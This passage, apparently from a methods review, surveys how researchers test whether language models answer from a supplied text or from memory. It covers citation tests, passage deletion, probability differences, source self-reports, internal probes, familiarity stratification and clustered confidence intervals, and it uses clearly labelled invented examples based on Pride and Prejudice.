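Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources. They had it answer questions from five retrieved passages, then copied a few words from a cited statement into a different passage and asked again. When that passage was relevant but had not been cited before, the model cited it for the statement 57% of the time. When it was a random passage, the model did so 12% of the time.

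Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article was still in the prompt.

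The researchers also measured how often the model cited each passage without the planted words, and subtracted that rate from the rate with them. The subtraction matters most for passages that the model had already cited for some other statement. It had cited all of these before planting and cited 79% to 90% of them somewhere in its answer afterwards, so the high rate after planting is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations. For passages it had not cited before, planting caused a false citation for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on a set of web questions.

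These experiments show that a model can choose a citation by matching words, but not that the answer came from memory. The model may have read Ledger's name in the article and then cited the wrong passage. To find out whether the answer depended on a passage, a tester has to remove that passage.

### Removing the supporting passage

Deleting a passage also shortens the prompt and interrupts the text, which may cause mistakes of its own. The tester therefore makes a second version, with the supporting passage left in and an unrelated passage of about the same length deleted, and compares the two falls in accuracy:

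removal effect = (A − A₁) − (A − A₂) = A₂ − A₁

Here A is the accuracy with the whole text, A₁ is the accuracy without the supporting passage, and A₂ is the accuracy without the unrelated passage. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly with the whole text, 62 without the supporting passages and 87 without the unrelated ones. Accuracy falls by 28 points in the first case and 3 in the second, so the removal effect is 25 points.

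Vohra, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?*, ran this comparison on questions about Wikipedia tables and the articles they link to. On 59 questions, accuracy was 14.7% when the supporting passage was deleted and 96.0% when another passage of similar length was deleted instead, a removal effect of about 81 points. Deleting the other passage did not clearly lower accuracy. But they had chosen questions that models had earlier answered correctly with the supporting passage and incorrectly without it, so the result shows that the control works but doesn't measure how much models usually depend on a passage. In a broader comparison, accuracy was about 30 points higher when the passage was present, although the prompts also differed in other ways.

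With a famous novel, the model will still answer many questions correctly after the supporting passages are deleted. In the invented example, it answers 62. Some of those answers may be guesses, and others may come from another chapter that mentions the same fact. A question about Lydia's bonnet is therefore a better test than one about Charlotte's marriage, which comes up throughout the book.

If a model still gives the same answer after the tester deletes every mention of it from the text and rules out guessing, this shows only that the model can answer without the text, as a closed-book test would. The model may still have used the text when the answer was there.

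If the model stops giving the answer when the passage is deleted, that is stronger evidence that the answer came from the passage, but the passage may only have cued the model's memory. The model may also remember the answer but leave it out because the prompt told it to use only the text, so the tester should repeat the deletion with a prompt that allows answers from memory.

### Changes in the probability of an answer

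Accuracy records only whether an answer is right. A finer measure is how much more probable the text makes it:

difference = log p(answer, given the text and the question) − log p(answer, given the question alone)

A large difference means that the answer depends heavily on the text. However, the difference cannot exceed −log p(answer, given the question alone), because no probability can be greater than 1. This limit is close to zero if the model has memorised the answer. The table uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

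| Answer | Probability without the novel | Probability with it | Difference | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lydia buys a bonnet (not remembered) | 0.01 | 0.95 | 4.55 | 4.61 |
| Charlotte marries Mr Collins (well known) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

If the model had already memorised the answer "Mr Collins", the difference would be tiny even if it processed the proposal scene correctly. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the model ignored the text or processed it but had already memorised the answer.

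Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, used the measure to find sentences that a supplied text does not support, scoring each sentence by its average difference per token. An unsupported sentence scored lower than a supported one 74.5% of the time on a collection made up mostly of summaries and descriptions of data, and 60.3% of the time on a collection of short factual answers, compared with 50% by chance.

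Bouke attributes the weaker result to answers that the model could give from memory. That fits the ceiling, but the short-answer collection also had the longest texts, and Bouke had to cut about a quarter of them. The question format alone does not explain the weaker result, because the measure worked well on the questions within the first collection. The probabilities also came from models that had not written the answers, so they show how much the scoring model depends on the text, which may differ from how the original model produced the sentence.

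Testers can help identify the passage an answer came from by removing one passage at a time and finding which removal lowers the answer's probability most. In Bouke's study, three people judged that the passage found this way fully or partly supported the sentence in 82.5% of 120 cases. If two passages contain the same fact, though, removing either one may change the probability very little.

Removing passages one at a time is also slow for a whole novel. *ContextCite* (2024) introduced a faster approach, which *AttriBoT* (2024) describes step by step. The program deletes many random combinations of passages, records the answer's probability each time and fits a simple linear model to the results. Each passage's score is its weight in the linear model. In the original tests, 32 combinations were enough to outperform the other methods. Because some combinations omit both copies of a repeated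 fact, the method should handle repetition better, but it can't delete what the language model remembers.

Probabilities can also be misleading when the answer is short. *SELD* (2026) gives an example in which Olmo-3-7B correctly answered "No" when asked whether Herbert Lang and Jason Goss were born in the same place. Deleting the sentence with Lang's birthplace lowered the likelihood of that answer by about 0.000005, while deleting an equally long sentence about an expedition lowered it by 0.037. By this measure, the expedition sentence mattered more. But "No" is a safe guess for any two people, so the model hardly needed the birthplace to answer.

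Contrastive decoding uses the same kind of difference to change the answer. As the model writes, the program compares each possible next token's score with and without the supplied text, and favours tokens that the text makes more likely. Shi and colleagues introduced a version called context-aware decoding in 2023 to make models follow the supplied text when it contradicts their memory.

Context-aware decoding can reduce accuracy when the text and the model's memory agree. Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, tested the method on TriviaQA with passages containing the answers. Llama 2 70B answered 79.7% of the questions correctly without a passage and 76.1% with one, but only 31.4% when context-aware decoding was used with the passage. The text adds little to the probability of an answer the model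 has already memorised, so the method can favour another word. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because OPT 66B, which answered only 39.7% correctly without a passage, also dropped from 62.4% to 24.5% when the method was used.

Zhao and colleagues' own method starts from the model's token scores without any text and adds the difference between its scores with a relevant and an irrelevant passage. This raised Llama 2 to 81.7%, partly by continuing to use the model's memorised knowledge, which a reading test needs to exclude. Contrastive decoding also changes the system under test, so a test result obtained with it doesn't describe the ordinary model.

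### Asking the model

The simplest method is to ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, investigated how models produce this source report. They gave four models from the OLMo and Qwen families a one-sentence document and a factual question, with instructions to use the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from knowledge. After each answer, the model was asked to report its source as "context" or "knowledge".

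| Document | Answer to "What is the capital of France?" | Expected source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris | Paris | Context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo | Tokyo | Context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa | Paris | Knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills | Paris | Knowledge |

They kept only runs in which both the answer and the report were as expected, and called these eligible. Between 92% and 100% of runs were eligible, except in one condition on the smaller OLMo model, where about 81% were.

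The experiments rely on the key-value cache. As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens to draw on, and it takes information from their values. The program saves the keys and values in the cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. A token's key and value also depend on the text before it, so the question about France has different cache entries after a document about Paris than after one about snow.

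This allowed Afendulev and colleagues to change what the model had stored without changing the words of the conversation:

1. The model read the document and answered the question.
2. The researchers removed the document's entries from the cache or swapped in those of another document. They left the entries for the question and answer alone.
3. They asked for the source.

None of the models' reports about the source of their answers changed when the researchers replaced the document. A model that had answered "Tokyo" still reported "context" when the new document was about Canada, even though it could quote that document when asked. The models were therefore not rechecking the answer against the document to produce the report.

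Next, the researchers paired runs with the same question and answer but different documents. For example, the model answered "Paris" in one run after reading that Paris is the capital, and in the other after reading about snow. They copied the question-and-answer entries from the first run's cache into the second, then asked the model in the second run where its answer came from. Its report changed from "knowledge" to "context", although the document was still about snow. Copying in the other direction changed "context" to "knowledge". On all four models, every eligible report changed to match the run that the entries came from. Copying between two runs with the same kind of document changed none of the reports.

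The results were nearly as clear with Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences, and 97.2% to 100% of reports followed the copied entries. On the two smaller models, the researchers also found a pattern in the stored values that distinguished runs with a supporting document from runs with an irrelevant one. Adding or subtracting this pattern after the answer reversed nearly every report. Doing so while the model was answering often changed the answer itself. With this change, OLMo switched from the document's answer to the remembered one 71% of the time when told to follow the document, and Qwen did so 51% of the time.

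A source report therefore depends on something the model stored while answering. Afendulev and colleagues say they have not established that source reports are accurate in general. They also do not know whether the stored trace records that the model used the document, or only that the document contained an answer.

This second uncertainty matters most for a reading test. When the document and memory both gave "Paris", the researchers expected "context" because the answer was in the document, but they could not independently confirm that the model had taken it from there. A model that reported "context" whenever it detected the answer in the document would have passed. The researchers also kept the document the same and changed only the instruction about whether to trust it, but the models' answers then differed too, so this did not separate using the document from merely having the answer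 available in it.

A tester can't reproduce the experiment by deleting the novel from a chat and sending the rest again, because the model would process the question and answer again without the novel and store different entries. The tester can instead check the model's source reports on cases where the source is certain. If the model reports "the novel" as the source of a remembered answer that the supplied chapters don't contain, its reports are unreliable.

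### Evidence from inside the model

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that retrieve each kind of answer. Most of this work concerns attention heads, which move information from one token to another. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 1,200 of them.

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models false sentences such as "The capital of France is Rome" and measured how much each attention head contributed to the answers "Paris" and "Rome". They identified memory heads, which promote the remembered answer, and context heads, which promote the answer in the text. Switching off selected context heads raised the share of remembered answers across eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%. Switching off memory heads raised the share of text-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

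One of their experiments comes close to an agreement case. They gave GPT-2 XL one sentence with the true capital and one with a false capital, and it chose the true capital 97.6% of the time. By blocking the flow of information from different words, they found that the model was copying the name from the true sentence and no longer retrieving it from memory. This is direct evidence that a model can use a text that tells it what it already knows, but GPT-2 XL is small and old, and the sentence came immediately before the question.

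The two kinds of head are also less distinct than they first appeared. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) compared single false sentences with whole paragraphs supporting the false answer. They took the four heads in the model Gemma 2B whose removal most increased the probability of the text's answer when the text was a single sentence. With paragraphs, removing two of the four lowered that probability instead. Removing one of these two raised the probability by 0.13 with a sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with a paragraph. Li and colleagues conclude that the same head can contribute to both memory and context, depending on the input.

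The wording of the question also affects whether a model answers from memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on false statements about capitals and other facts. For Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course" changed the rate of remembered answers by 95 percentage points. A tester therefore can't assume that memory heads identified on questions about capitals play the same role when the model reads a novel.

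A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained one to determine whether an answer came from the text or from memory. Each training example had only one source for the answer, so the two could not conflict. If the model knew a fact, they removed the answer from the passage so that it had to come from memory. They left the answer in for facts the model did not know. On two other sets of questions, where only one source was available, the probe was right 92% to 99% of the time.

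Brink and colleagues then applied the probe to questions that the model could answer from either source, and it classed 87.1% of the answers as coming from the text. That would be good news for reading tests, but there is no independent record of the true source to check it against. The result is also open to some doubt because the probe's score fell to 0.724 when the right answer was placed in an unrelated passage. That is still well above chance, and a more complex classifier scored only 0.541. But the fall suggests that the probe responds partly to whether the answer appears in the prompt, which it always does when the text and the model's memory agree.

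A tester could improve on this by training the probe on the novel used in the test. Invented details planted in the book would provide answers that can come only from the text, and questions about deleted scenes would provide answers that can come only from memory. The tester should add misleading cases, such as a chapter that mentions Mr Collins but not whom Charlotte marries. If the probe still classified remembered answers correctly in these cases, its results on the unedited novel would be some evidence of where the answers came from. The results would apply only to that model, and the tester would need access to the model's internal activity, which companies rarely give for their commercial models.

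## Comparing famous with obscure texts and combining the controls

A tester who has only scores can still use stratification, which means sorting works by how familiar they are to the model and checking whether the result under study differs between groups.

Famous and obscure novels also differ in difficulty, so comparing them works better when the result is a difference between two scores on the same book, such as the gain from a new method. A hard book lowers the score both with and without the method, so its difficulty partly cancels out.

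### Stand-ins for familiarity

The tester can measure familiarity with memory probes, but many studies sort works by something easier to look up.

| Stand-in | Main fault |
|---|---|
| Published study guides | Reflect what schools teach, mostly in English-speaking countries |
| Page views | Reflect current interest, which a new film can raise after the training cutoff |
| Downloads from a free library | Leave out books still in copyright |
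| Publication before the training cutoff | Means only that the model could have seen the text |
| Counts in the training data | Require open training data, which few developers provide |

Download counts give some indication of what a model remembers. *RECAP* (2025) describes a method for extracting book passages from models. With GPT-4.1, the method recovered far fewer passages from five little-read books on Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright works, than from popular ones.

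An experiment in *Hubble* suggests that popular books may be easier to recite because the training data contains more copies of them. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text to which they had added book passages and other documents, choosing at random how many copies of each to include, from none to 256. The more often a text appeared, relative to the size of the training data, the better the models memorised it. Download counts are only an indirect guide to the number of copies. Even an exact count would not be enough, because the same number of copies had less effect in a larger training set, and the models could forget a text that appeared only early in training.

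An advantage of using publication dates is that the same text can be old for one model and new for another. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models articles in 18 languages, asked the questions in English, and measured how much worse the answers were when the article was not in English. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.076 for articles published before a model's cutoff and 0.086 for later ones. Memory may therefore have hidden part of the gap, though the interval for the difference just reached zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro could not contribute to the comparison because all 150 articles were older than its cutoff.

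In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) test how well a model can answer as a writer of 1831 to 1930 would. They avoided well-known authors when choosing source books. To check for memorised knowledge, they asked four models to fill in 60 hidden names from 16 of the books, and the models got none right in 240 attempts. In a multiple-choice version, a model's score on a book's names had almost no correlation with its score on the test questions about that book (−0.014, across 64 pairs of model and book). With so few pairs, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.26 to 0.23. Because famous books were left out, there was also little memory that could affect the scores, so the result is reassuring about this test but not about tests on famous novels.

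### When a gain is smaller on famous novels

In *ARCANE*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can play a character as that character would behave at a given point in a novel. They gave the model a "character arc", a description of how the character has changed up to that point. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 100, and they measured how much the arc raised scores over the best of five other prompts, which included chapter summaries and retrieved passages.

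The gain was 3.0 points on *Harry Potter*, 5.1 on *Don Quixote* and 5.6 on *Anna Karenina*. Song and colleagues argue that memory does not explain the gain, because the method still helped on the most famous book. They also report that, among the four out-of-copyright books, the gain tends to fall as downloads rise. But *Anna Karenina* has both more downloads and a larger gain than *Don Quixote*, and four books are too few to establish a trend.

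If the arc helps the model recall a plot it has memorised, the gain should be larger on famous books, but if the model can already recall what the arc contains, the gain should be smaller. The low figure for *Harry Potter* is evidence against the first possibility but fits the second. Song and colleagues apply the second prediction to novels, saying that memory would shrink the gain on famous titles, and the first to characters, saying that it would enlarge the gain on central figures. They count the slightly larger gain on supporting characters as evidence against memory.

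They also tested two less popular Victorian novels, *He Knew He Was Right* and *The Odd Women*. The table compares these with the five main books. The last two columns give the score when the prompt contained only the character's identity and the chapter, so the model had to rely on memory or guess.

| Model | Gain, main books | Gain, less popular | No context, main books | No context, less popular |
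|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.6 | 6.6 | 52.9 | 51.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.7 | 7.3 | 52.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.2 | 3.8 | 37.2 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.7 | 3.9 | 43.7 | 39.5 |
| ARCANE 8B | 8.4 | 12.5 | 43.0 | 40.8 |
| ARCANE 32B | 8.4 | 12.3 | 49.9 | 46.7 |

Every model gained more from the arc on the less popular novels, which is expected if memory partly replaces the arc on famous ones. But without context, the models scored only 1 to 4 points lower on the less popular novels, so the two groups may not differ much in familiarity, or the models may be guessing well from general knowledge of fiction. Unchecked errors could also explain the larger gain. Human readers checked the arcs for the main books and rejected 18 of 223, but nobody checked the arcs for the two less popular novels. One automated process produced both the arcs and the reference answers, so the same error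 could appear in both and inflate the gain.

The study gives good evidence that the method works on books of different popularity, but it doesn't rule out that memory affects the size of the gain.

### When fame seems to make no difference

In *Story Ribbons*, Yeh, Menon and colleagues (2025) built a program that uses language models to extract scenes, characters and quotations from stories and draw them as a chart. They ran it on 22 well-known works, 8 lesser-known ones and 6 stories that GPT-4o mini had written for the study. They found no significant difference in performance between the well-known and lesser-known works.

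A work counted as well-known if both SparkNotes and LitCharts had a guide to it. Goethe's *Faust*, Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* and *Dream of the Red Chamber*, one of China's most famous novels, therefore counted as lesser-known, so the comparison was partly between two sets of famous works.

The generated stories are a better comparison because no model could have trained on them. The program's quotations were genuine 90% of the time for these stories, compared with 85% for human-written works other than plays. Memory would favour the human-written works, so it doesn't seem to have helped much. However, the generated stories were much shorter, and GPT-4o mini, which wrote them, also did most of the extraction, so its own prose may have been unusually easy for it to copy.

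Removing a book from the training data avoids the problem of comparing different books. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SitEmb-v1.5*, did this with a retrieval model, which finds passages relevant to a query but does not write answers. They trained one version with questions about Victor Hugo's *Notre-Dame de Paris* and another without them, then tested both on 510 queries about the novel. The first version found 68.98% of the right passages in its top ten results and the second found 69.60%, a difference equivalent to about three queries.

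The test is well controlled but narrow. Wu and colleagues changed only the last stage of training. They started from an existing Qwen model whose training data probably included such a famous novel, so both versions may have retained knowledge of it.

### Counting answers in open training data

When the training data are open, a tester can count how often each answer appears. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) did this for nanochat, a family of small models trained on a public collection of 97 million web documents. For each question in two standard tests, Natural Questions and SQuAD, they searched the collection for documents containing the exact answer, then had another model check whether each document really answered the question. They found support for 66.2% of the questions in Natural Questions and 70.9% of those in SQuAD. The sorting seems to have worked, because on the remaining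 questions one of the larger nanochat models, when given no text, produced the exact answer only 0.8% of the time for Natural Questions and 1.5% for SQuAD.

When given no text, the larger models were more than twice as accurate on answers found in over 50 documents as on those found in one to five. Supplying a passage containing the answer greatly reduced the effect of frequency, especially on SQuAD, but did not remove it, so the text helped most with rare answers.

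Gu and colleagues also supplied the original SQuAD passage for every question and compared answers that were in the training data with answers that were not. These results are for one of the largest models, with 2.2 billion weights.

| How they marked the replies | Answer in training data | Answer not in training data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 72.1% | 61.0% | 11.1 points |
| Judged by a language model | 77.9% | 73.7% | 4.2 points |

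They conclude that memory helps even when the text contains the answer. But much of the larger gap comes from the marking. Long or oddly worded answers are less likely to appear word for word on the web and are harder to reproduce exactly, so they are more common in the second group and lower its exact-match score. Some of the remaining 4.2 points may reflect harder questions.

They also tried irrelevant passages, which lowered accuracy on questions whose answers were in the training data. Accuracy fell from 22.6% with no text to 19.4% on Natural Questions, and from 16.9% to 15.4% on SQuAD. A full evaluation should therefore include an irrelevant-text condition.

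### One evaluation with all the controls

Suppose a tester wants to know how well a model reads *Pride and Prejudice*. The following evaluation and all its scores are invented. It uses three texts, each with 100 questions that call for a short free answer:

- the original novel
- an altered copy, edited consistently so that the answers to the same 100 questions change
- a historical romance of similar length, published well after the training cutoff

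An unseen novel can still contain material the model has memorised. In their study of memorised wording, Cooper and colleagues paired *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a newer book in the same series, and found that the newer book repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The tester should avoid questions about quoted material and, when testing plot, should also avoid sequels to known books.

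The model answers each question with the right text, with no text, and with an unrelated novel of the same length. All three prompts name the book in the question and tell the model to follow the supplied text where it gives the answer, and otherwise to answer from memory or guess. Telling the model to use only the text would hide the remembered answers that the tester needs to count.

da Silva and Eicher define the context gain as the score with the text minus the score without it. Their own prompts were not matched, since one required answers from the passage and the other asked for prior knowledge. In the invented evaluation, the scores and gains are:

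| Text | With the text | Without it | With an irrelevant text | Gain over no text | Gain over irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88 | 60 | 52 | 28 | 36 |
| Altered | 78 | 2 | 2 | 76 | 76 |
| Unseen | 74 | 6 | 5 | 68 | 69 |

The original and altered versions share their questions, so the tester can run the questions once without the text and mark the replies against both answer keys. The number of correct answers falls from 60 with the original key to 2 with the altered key, because answers that match Austen's text are wrong for the altered version.

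Compared with giving the model no text, supplying the text raises the score by 48 points more for the altered novel than for the original, and by 40 points more for the unseen novel than for the original. Each comparison rules out only some of the possible explanations.

| Comparison | What it rules out | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the text or without (88 and 60) | The text has no effect | The text may only prompt the model to recall answers |
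| Original or irrelevant text (88 and 52) | Any long text would raise the score as much | The same possibility of prompted recall |
| Altered, with the text or without (78 and 2) | Memory or guessing supplied most of the altered answers | Memory may have helped to find the right scenes |
| Original or altered, both with the text (88 and 78) | The questions or the plot as a whole differ in difficulty | Memory may have helped on the original or misled the model on the altered copy, or the edits may have made it harder to read |
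| Unseen, with the text or without (74 and 6) | Memory or guessing supplied most of the answers | The model may read this novel better or worse than Austen's |

### The ceiling on the gain

A model that scores 60% without the text can gain at most 40 points when given it. Because of this ceiling effect, the 48-point difference between the gains may not mean that the model makes much less use of the original novel than of the altered one.

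A perfect reader with the same memory would gain 40 points on the original, 98 on the altered version and 94 on the unseen novel. Its gains on the original and altered versions would differ by 58 points, even though it read both perfectly.

Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain allows for the ceiling:

share of possible gain = (score with the text − score without it) / (100 − score without it)

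This gives 70% for the original, 78% for the altered novel and 72% for the unseen one, so most of the apparent difference disappears. The shares are still not fully comparable, because the remaining room for improvement on the original consists of questions the model could not answer from memory, which are likely to be about minor details.

A better approach is to compare the same questions in both versions, separating those the model answered correctly without the text from the rest.

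| Questions about *Pride and Prejudice* | Right with the original | Right with the altered text |
|---|---|---|
| 60 answered correctly without the text | 58 | 48 |
| 40 not answered correctly without the text | 30 | 30 |

On the 40 questions it had not answered correctly without the text, the model did equally well with both versions, so the edits probably didn't make the novel harder to read in general. The whole 10-point difference comes from the questions it could answer without the text. Either the model answered some of these from memory when it failed to find the answer in the original, or it made mistakes on the altered copy because it remembered the original. Counting how many wrong answers match Austen's version would not show which happened, since a model may also give her answer after reading the altered sentence and rejecting it.

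If memory did both, a model with no memory of the novel would score between 78 and 88. The score could be below 78 if memory also helped the tested model find the right scenes in the altered copy.

### How far a few books can support a conclusion

The 10-point difference between the original and altered versions comes from 100 questions, so some of it may be chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing scores question by question, which removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for two sets of scores on the same questions:

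standard error = √(variance of the differences / number of questions)

Suppose the model gets 14 questions right only with the original and 4 right only with the altered copy. The differences are then +1 for 14 questions, −1 for 4 and 0 for the other 82, with a variance of about 0.17. The standard error is 4.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 2 to 18 points.

That interval applies only to other questions of the same kind about *Pride and Prejudice*. To draw a conclusion about famous novels in general, the tester has to repeat the evaluation on more of them. Suppose ten novels with 100 questions each give differences of 10, 3, 17, 6, 14, −2, 9, 21, 5 and 7 points, an average of 9.

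Treating all 1,000 questions as independent would give an interval of roughly 6 to 12 points. But questions about one novel share its plot, its fame and the quality of the tester's edits, so their results tend to rise and fall together. The interval should therefore be clustered by book. When every book has the same number of questions, the tester can do this by treating each book's difference as a single observation:

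interval = average ± t × s / √B

Here B is the number of books, s is the standard deviation of their differences, and t is a multiplier that grows as the number of books falls. With ten books, s is 6.8 and t is 2.26, so the interval runs from about 4 to 14 points, nearly twice as wide as the first interval. With only the first four books, the average is still 9, but the interval runs from about −1 to 19 and now includes zero.

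If the books have different numbers of questions, a program can resample them instead. The software library *evalci* (2026) repeatedly draws whole groups of related items, such as all the questions about one passage, and recalculates the result each time. Da Silva and Eicher did the same with their 150 articles.

The tester also has to resample at the right level. Song and colleagues resampled character arcs within each of their five main books. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the gain over one of the other prompts was 4.66 points, with an interval from 3.80 to 5.51. That interval describes how the gain might vary with other arcs from the same five books, not with other books, though the gain stayed positive when they left out each book in turn.

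Comparing famous novels with unseen ones takes even more books, because the tester can't pair questions across the two groups. If scores vary between books with a standard deviation of 10 points, a comparison of ten famous novels with ten unseen ones gives an interval of about 9 points either side of the measured difference. The test could easily miss a real advantage of 5 points on the famous novels.

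Adding books narrows the interval more than adding questions about the same books. In the invented example, the interval is 4.9 points either way. Even an unlimited number of questions about the ten famous novels would narrow it only to about 3.9. Spreading the original 1,000 questions over twenty novels, 50 per novel, would narrow it to about 3.7.
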